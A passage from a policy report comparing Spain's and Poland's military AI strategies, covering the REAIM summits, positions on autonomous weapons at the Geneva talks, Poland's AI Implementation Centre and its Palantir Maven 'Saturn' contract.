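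More than 50 countries had endorsed the document from The Hague, and more than 60 had endorsed the one from Seoul. The United States had backed both and China the first, but neither backed Spain's. Several delegates said tension between Washington and its European allies had made some governments wary of signing anything jointly, according to the Reuters report in Dawn, *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026). RSIS adds that the summit lost momentum because it slipped from 2025 into 2026. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described a prisoner's dilemma in which governments want responsible limits but fear restricting themselves while their adversaries do not.

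The REAIM summits will continue despite the weaker result in A Coruña. Robles had met her Kenyan counterpart there, and on 19 June Kenya announced that it would host the fourth summit in Nairobi on 7 and 8 April 2027. RSIS (2026) saw this as a sign that middle powers can keep REAIM going without the superpowers, but argued that REAIM must explain what it offers that other forums do not. The UN had scheduled three days of informal talks on military AI in Geneva for that same month. In *AI in the Military Domain*, Vestner and Cleobury (2026) treat the UN discussions as a new forum for global rules. Spain has wanted REAIM and the UN discussions connected from the start. Alberto Ucelay, the foreign ministry official who closed the A Coruña summit, asked that its conclusions feed into the UN debates.

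The ministry held its second conference on responsible military AI in Soria on 22 and 23 September, following the first in Jaén in November 2025. Isdefe's *II Conference on Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* lists preparing for the coming REAIM summits among the conference's aims.

### Do Robles and Roca disagree?

Roca told the Madrid conference in October 2025 that the worst thing companies and public administrations can do about AI is not to use it. He called it a necessary tool for combat in cyberspace. Just over three months later, Robles stressed ethics. The remarks are compatible, because Roca was addressing an industry panel about whether to adopt AI, while Robles, who had already called it essential, was discussing the conditions for using it. Ministerio de Defensa's *Defensa apuesta por una Inteligencia Artificial responsable que aporte ventaja operativa*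 (2026), the ministry's note on the Soria conference, combines the two points in its headline, which promises responsible AI that brings an operational advantage.

They could still conflict in practice, most easily in Roca's own field. An attacker's software can move through a network in seconds. If a person must approve every countermeasure, the defence may come too late, but software acting alone may cut off a hospital that shares the network. Testing and certification also take months, during which the forces go without the tool. Roca considers that delay a drawback, and the 2023 principles do not indicate how much is acceptable.

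### Spain's case on autonomous weapons

Spain supports the two-tier approach. In a joint paper for the Geneva talks in July 2022, Spain, Finland, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden proposed that states outlaw lethal weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command. States would regulate other weapons with autonomous functions so that people keep appropriate control and remain accountable. The ban would be narrow and would not cover even the tank-hunting drone, which has a crew and a commander.

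Spain went further at the Ibero-American summit in Santo Domingo in March 2023, where it joined Portugal, Andorra and the Latin American members in a communiqué calling for a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons. Yet it was not among the seven countries that proposed opening negotiations in 2026. It backs a treaty in principle, as its votes at the UN also suggest, but has left others to lead the campaign.

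Spain's April 2025 reply to resolution 79/239, which concerns military AI in general, includes several passages that bear on weapons. Spain states that humans must be able to supervise any AI system and that the final decision must not pass to machines. If the final decision is the one to strike a particular tank, a drone that attacks the tank without human approval breaks this rule. Elsewhere in the reply, Spain uses looser wording and promises only that critical decisions will not pass "exclusively" to AI. Under that wording, a crew that launched the drone with careful instructions could argue that it had shared the decision.

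López Calderón's speech has the same ambiguity. He called "human in the loop" a non-negotiable legal and moral requirement. The phrase usually means that a person approves each attack, but he used it to mean that people always remain ultimately accountable for what an AI system does. A commander can be accountable for an attack by a drone that nobody was watching. Spain's public statements therefore rule out weapons for which nobody is accountable, but leave open whether a person must approve each attack.

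The non-proliferation strategy, *Estrategia Nacional contra la Proliferación de Armas de Destrucción Masiva* (Consejo de Seguridad Nacional, 2026), is mainly about nuclear, radiological, chemical and biological weapons. The National Security Council approved it in December 2025, and the government published it on 16 February 2026. It mentions AI as a technology that malicious actors might exploit, but is more useful for understanding Spain's view of arms control as a whole. In it, the council commits Spain to the multilateral system but criticises Russia for blocking a series of forums, including a 2023 review conference on chemical weapons. Russia could block the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons in the same way, because they also need its consent.

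### EU and NATO rules

López Calderón told the summit that Spain had "adopted and expanded upon" NATO's principles, and that they are requirements for any AI system in the alliance. Calling them requirements overstates their legal status, but it fairly describes what Spain is trying to do at home, where the secretary of state's resolution turns them into ministry policy. Spanish staff also take part in NATO's Data and AI Review Board and pass on its advice, including a toolkit for assessing whether a system meets the principles. The board is Spain's main practical route to common standards, because Spain is outside the E5 and was not among the five countries that announced the Rennes centre. Spain does, however, work with the British, French, German and Italian staff colleges on AI in military education.

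The EU's AI Act does not cover purely military systems, so Spain's privacy principle goes beyond what the Act requires of them. The ministry's reason is that training a model can require collecting huge amounts of personal data. A shared commitment to privacy may also help firms that sell to both military and civilian customers. AESIA, the agency that supervises AI in Spain, is based in A Coruña.

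Spain's harder problem with Europe is the supply of AI technology. López Calderón wants sovereign systems and Robles wants Spanish industry to lead, but the Foro de Empresas Innovadoras concluded that the EU cannot achieve full technological sovereignty in AI. The EU depends on others for AI chips and the platforms behind command-and-control software, and suppliers can restrict how a buyer uses a system after the sale. A ministry that cannot inspect or change a foreign model would also struggle to carry out the audits its strategy requires.

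## Poland: AI placed under the cyber command

Poland's cyber command is in charge of introducing military AI, a broader role than that of Spain's, which is one of several military users. Cezary Tomczyk, a deputy defence minister, proposed the ministry's AI strategy, and Defence Minister Władysław Kosiniak-Kamysz signed it. A centre inside the Cyberspace Defence Forces carries out much of the strategy.

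These forces are a young branch. General Karol Molenda became their first commander in 2022, and they work on cryptography and secure communications as well as defending military networks, according to TVP Info's *Mariusz Chmielewski nowym dowódcą Wojsk Obrony Cyberprzestrzeni*. They already had the networks and programmers that an AI centre needs, and constant practice in defending against attacks. Tomczyk put the attacks on Polish military networks at about 5,000 a year, or one every two hours, according to Daily Mare's *Polish armed forces invest in artificial intelligence. AI implementation center established*. Molenda often said that the number of attacks on Poland kept rising.

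### The strategy to 2039

Sources give conflicting dates for the strategy. The cover of the Ministry of National Defence's *Resortowa strategia sztucznej inteligencji do roku 2039* (2024) gives August 2024, and Defence24's *From strategy to practical use. How Polish Armed Forces introduce AI* reports that the ministry released it in November. But at a press conference on 3 March 2025, Kosiniak-Kamysz said he had signed it "a few weeks ago", according to 300Polityka (2025). Another deputy minister, Paweł Bejda (2025), said in a written reply to parliament that the strategy took effect in 2024. A written reply is better evidence than a remark at a press conference, so Kosiniak-Kamysz was probably being imprecise. In March 2025 the ministry adopted two follow-up plans, one for introducing AI and one for the new centre.

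The ministry acknowledged that it started with no documents of its own on data and AI, although Polish officials had helped to draft allied ones. It also acknowledged that nobody was clearly in charge and that units kept their data in separate stores. The ministry expects that by 2039 Poland will be unable to deter attacks or defend itself without technologies such as AI. It wants to use AI in autonomous combat systems, intelligence analysis, logistics, cyber defence, training and advice to commanders.

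The strategy has three goals but no dated stages, and it leaves milestones and indicators to the follow-up plan. The first goal is preparation, which covers people, computing power, data, law and organisation. The second is large-scale deployment, starting with mature commercial technology and fairly simple projects that bring quick benefits. The third is to protect Polish systems and know-how from sabotage, theft and unwanted foreign investment. The ministry must revise the strategy at least every three years, so a new version should appear in 2027.

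The ministry wants to license and certify soldiers who operate AI systems, and to offer AI specialists terms similar to those of its cybersecurity staff. It also wants to use reservists who work with AI in civilian life. Companies and universities need military data to train their models, but much of it is secret or badly organised, so the ministry plans to look at removing identifying details or generating synthetic data that resembles the real data.

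### The AI Implementation Centre

Kosiniak-Kamysz announced the centre, known by its Polish initials CISI, on 3 March 2025 at a meeting with cyber soldiers in Legionowo, near Warsaw. He said that "in a few years" no army would be able to function without AI. The centre's main fields are intelligence analysis, autonomous combat systems, decision support and logistics, according to Altair's *Powołanie Centrum Implementacji Sztucznej Inteligencji* (2025). It coordinates projects across the ministry, works with industry and universities, and checks whether commercial products suit military use.

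Colonel Piotr Turek heads CISI, according to Spider's Web's *Wojsko Polskie zbuduje własny system obronny. Odetnie się od zagranicznych sieci* (2026). The centre's staff numbers and budget are unconfirmed. The report mentions billions of złoty for military AI, but that money is for the whole Polish effort, not just the centre.

By April 2026 CISI had completed five pilot projects, mostly in cybersecurity and battlefield awareness, according to Warsaw Business Journal's *Military in Poland developing command and cyber defense systems* (2026). The cyber command is also developing AIRON, a set of AI services for the ministry and the armed forces. AIRON has separate versions for classified and unclassified networks, so that secret documents stay on the classified network. In February 2026 the cyber command agreed to work with Dell and with SpeakLeash, the foundation behind the Polish language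 model Bielik. Altair (2026) reports that they will test AI for places with strict security and poor communications, and that CISI will have an important role.

The ministry has also fielded GEOINT, software that automatically receives video and flight data from drones, analyses them and puts the results on a map. Bejda did not credit it to CISI. The centre's remit includes autonomous combat systems, but there is no confirmation that it has fielded one.

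Under the strategy, CISI is supposed to develop AI and also write the standards, testing methods and levels of acceptable risk. This creates a conflict of interest, because a team under pressure to deliver has a reason to set easy tests. To guard against this, the ministry planned for policy offices in the ministry and the General Staff to supervise the whole effort, and for officials to consider a separate centre for testing and certification. It is unconfirmed whether either check now exists.

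### Who holds the offices

| Office | Holder, with latest confirmation | Role in military AI |
|---|---|---|
| Defence minister | Władysław Kosiniak-Kamysz (November 2026) | Signed the strategy; approves major purchases |
| Deputy minister | Unconfirmed for late 2026; Cezary Tomczyk held the post in March 2025 | Proposed the strategy |
| Chief of the General Staff | General Wiesław Kukuła (November 2026) | Sets out what the forces need |
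| Cyberspace Defence Forces | Brigadier General Mariusz Chmielewski (from June 2026) | Defends networks; introduces AI |
| CISI | Colonel Piotr Turek (August 2026) | Develops, tests and introduces AI tools |
| Cyberspace Resources Centre | Zbigniew Podosek (November 2026) | Signed the largest known AI contract |
| Armament Agency | Unconfirmed for late 2026; General Artur Kuptel held the post in 2025 | Buys weapons and equipment |
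| Drone forces | Unconfirmed for late 2026; General Mirosław Bodnar held the post in 2025 | Develops the use of unmanned systems |
| National Centre for Research and Development | Unconfirmed for late 2026 | Funds defence research |

Molenda no longer commands the cyber forces. In March 2026 he became a "Cyber Champion", an adviser to the NATO commander responsible for planning the alliance's future forces. His deputy, Chmielewski, took over in June, as the ministry had announced in a May newsletter on gov.pl (2026). He is a military scientist who has researched AI and decision-support systems, and he used to run IT projects at the ministry. As deputy commander, he said the forces already used large language models, but only on closed military networks.

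Research is more scattered. The National Centre for Research and Development funds projects such as WEKTOR, a microwave weapon against drones. NCBJ, the national nuclear research centre, is coordinating that project until 2028. Military universities and the Military Communications Institute do some of the research. The Łukasiewicz network of state institutes is moving from theory towards products for the army and industry, according to Gazeta Prawna's *Łukasiewicz stawia na wdrożenia dla armii i przemysłu* (2026). In a July newsletter on gov.pl (2026), the defence ministry announced 351 million złoty for developing military technology.

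A second centre with almost the same name, CESAR (the Centre for Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Automation and Robotics), has existed since September. It is a civilian alliance of universities and institutes. A deputy science minister said it would also help national security by working with military universities, according to Nauka w Polsce's *Centrum CESAR połączy kompetencje jednostek naukowych w zakresie AI, automatyzacji i robotyki* (2026).

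### Saturn, a $300 million subscription

On 27 November 2026 the ministry signed a five-year contract worth about $300 million with the American company Palantir for the Maven Smart System, which the Polish forces will call Saturn. The software combines information from drones, satellites, radars and other sources into one picture and suggests what to do next. People make the final decision, according to Geekweek Interia's *Polska armia kupiła od USA kontrowersyjny system sztucznej inteligencji* (2026). Warsaw Business Journal's *Ministry of Defense happy with purchase of AI from Palantir* (2026) reports that the ministry also plans to use the system for logistics, cyber defence and training.

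Podosek signed for the armed forces, and the five years will begin once the cyber command puts the system into service. The military's cyber side therefore handles this purchase as well as the AI that Poland builds itself.

Kosiniak-Kamysz called the contract a "watershed moment" and compared it to buying F-35 fighters or Apache helicopters, according to The News International's *Poland signs major $300 million contract with Palantir over five years* (2026). Marek Świerczyński reports in *Czar czy czort?* (2026) that the army spent three years studying Maven while trying to build something similar, and concluded that it needed the American system. Palantir has been developing its product for more than a decade, and Świerczyński thinks the Polish version could not catch up within a few years.

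Like the decision-support tools planned in Italy, Saturn can influence strikes without firing anything. Świerczyński describes software that marks targets and their priorities on a three-dimensional model of the terrain in a fraction of a second. In its strategy, the ministry warns about excessive trust in machines and bad decisions caused by AI hallucinations.

### The dispute over Palantir

Critics mostly object to dependence. Wojciech Klicki of the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, warned that the deal would tie Poland more closely to the United States and weaken the prospects of European alternatives. Piotr Mieczkowski, an industry representative, criticised the reliance on non-European technology. Protesters had demanded public scrutiny and an independent audit before the signing, according to Warsaw Business Journal's *Experts criticize Poland’s deal with Palantir*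 (2026). A month earlier, Tomasz Stankiewicz (2026), in *Dane polskiej armii w amerykańskich rękach?*, pointed out that Germany, France and Switzerland were keeping Palantir away from sensitive data while Poland negotiated.

The ministry replies that the army will keep the servers, the data and the encryption keys. Palantir will have no remote access, won't be able to switch the system off from a distance, and may not change the software in ways that break these rules. Kosiniak-Kamysz called the contract one of the most closely examined in the ministry's history. The intelligence services, prosecutors and the bodies responsible for digital affairs and security reviewed it after tests and exercises.

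These are good answers to the fear of spying or a sudden shutdown, but they address the other objections less well. All the reviewers the minister listed are part of the Polish state, so the protesters did not get their independent audit. Klicki's point also still applies, because Saturn is a subscription. By 2031 or 2032 Polish staffs will have organised their work around it, and if no European product is ready by then, Palantir will be in a strong position to set the price.

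In 2025 Jarosław Sachajko, a member of the lower house of parliament, had asked about work on a single system combining Polish satellites, drones, robotics and AI. Bejda answered that military institutes and Polish companies, including the state-owned group PGZ and the drone maker WB Group, were taking part in related work, but he did not promise that the result would be purely Polish.

### Poland's case on autonomous weapons

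The Polish ministry's vision for 2039 includes autonomous combat systems that can carry out offensive and defensive missions without direct human involvement, because they could be more precise and would keep soldiers out of danger.

The strategy requires human judgement in military operations and people who take responsibility for the results. Teams of humans and machines are the default way to introduce AI. Commanders must be able to account for decisions through the chain of command, weigh the risks against the benefits and limit biased or unpredictable behaviour. Controls apply throughout a weapon's life. A crew could probably launch the tank-hunting drone under these rules, since they do not require a person to approve each strike.

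The ministry has not decided how much control it would give AI. It lists the loss of human control among the dangers of autonomous weapons, along with enemy hijacking and the dehumanisation of war. But it also says that giving command-and-control functions to an AI system may require new rules. It treats whether AI should be allowed to decide on a strike as a separate legal and ethical question, and does not answer it.

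At the Geneva talks in 2023, Poland joined the United States, Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom in proposing *Draft articles on autonomous weapon systems*. The seven countries based their prohibitions on the existing law of war, which would rule out, for example, autonomous weapons designed to attack civilians. For other systems they proposed precautions, such as limits on the types of target and on where and how long a weapon operates. The crew of the tank-hunting drone already sets such limits.

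Poland's official reason for abstaining in the UN votes of 2024 and 2025 is unconfirmed, but the strategy offers some clues. In it, the ministry says that nobody can ignore the competition in military AI and that states still lack ways to enforce international agreements on it. Nearly all of its arms control measures, such as export controls and limits on the flow of components, aim to keep "military-grade" AI away from hostile states and armed groups. They would restrict Poland's adversaries much more than Poland. This is consistent with scepticism about a treaty, but the ministry does not reject one, and it cites the 2023 UN resolution on autonomous weapons among the efforts to set common standards.

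Polish officials usually cite Ukraine to argue for speed. Kosiniak-Kamysz said at the Palantir signing that without such tools Ukraine's forces would have been much less likely to survive. Kukuła said his staff analyse the war every day and that the war shows the value of software that helps commanders make decisions and manage their forces. He called AI a force multiplier that reduces the risks of Poland's position on NATO's eastern flank, where time and distance matter most. General Piotr Chodowiec of the General Staff made a similar point about soldiers who have no time to study satellite images.

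These arguments support using AI as a decision aid, and someone could accept all of them and still want a person to approve every strike. Jamming is the stronger link between Ukraine and autonomous weapons. When a drone loses its radio link, either software finishes the attack or the drone is wasted. The strategy calls for AI that runs on the equipment and keeps working when communications fail. It also lists interference as a possible cause of unpredictable behaviour in autonomous weapons, so autonomy is most useful in conditions that are also among the most dangerous for using it.

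Poland is already preparing to assemble one weapon that the government calls autonomous. On 6 July 2026, PGZ and its Bydgoszcz aircraft works signed an agreement with the American company Anduril on Barracuda-500 cruise missiles, according to gov.pl's *Poland strengthens its security and deepens defense cooperation with the United States* (2026). Production in Poland would follow assembly. The missile may not be an autonomous weapon in the sense used at the Geneva talks, because a missile can steer itself to a target that an officer has chosen.

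### EU and NATO rules, and American suppliers

The ministry calls NATO Poland's most important alliance and the main forum for consultation on AI. It cites NATO's AI strategy as a guide to responsible use and wants Polish systems to work with those of Poland's allies. Compatibility with NATO systems was a key reason for choosing Maven, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Polskie wojsko kupuje amerykański system. MON zdecydował* (2026). NATO's operational command had bought its own version in 2025. Poland is also planning a "combat cloud" on a NATO network standard, which would let a drone send a sighting directly to an artillery battery.

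The strategy cites the EU's AI Act alongside NATO's principles, even though the Act does not cover purely military systems. The ministry seems to regard the Act as a source of good practice, and does not object to it or ask for wider exemptions. It wants flexible technical standards that still keep systems safe.

The ministry gives "the highest priority" in AI research and development to cooperation with the United States, and names Britain, France and Germany as its preferred European partners. It is also cautious about suppliers, and calls for strict security rules on AI purchases and a review of where Polish systems depend on particular hardware. The assurances about Saturn follow the same approach of buying American technology while trying to keep control of how it runs.

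The EU is now financing a large part of Poland's rearmament, which may make this harder. In May 2026 Poland became the first member state to sign an agreement under SAFE, the EU's defence loan programme, for almost €44 billion. Under SAFE, components from outside the EU, the European Economic Area and Ukraine can generally make up no more than 35% of a product's cost. A week before it signed with Palantir, Poland also announced that it intended to join the French-led AI centre in Rennes. Kosiniak-Kamysz has not had to choose between the two so far, and the Palantir contract leaves him free to pay for European alternatives while Saturn is in use.
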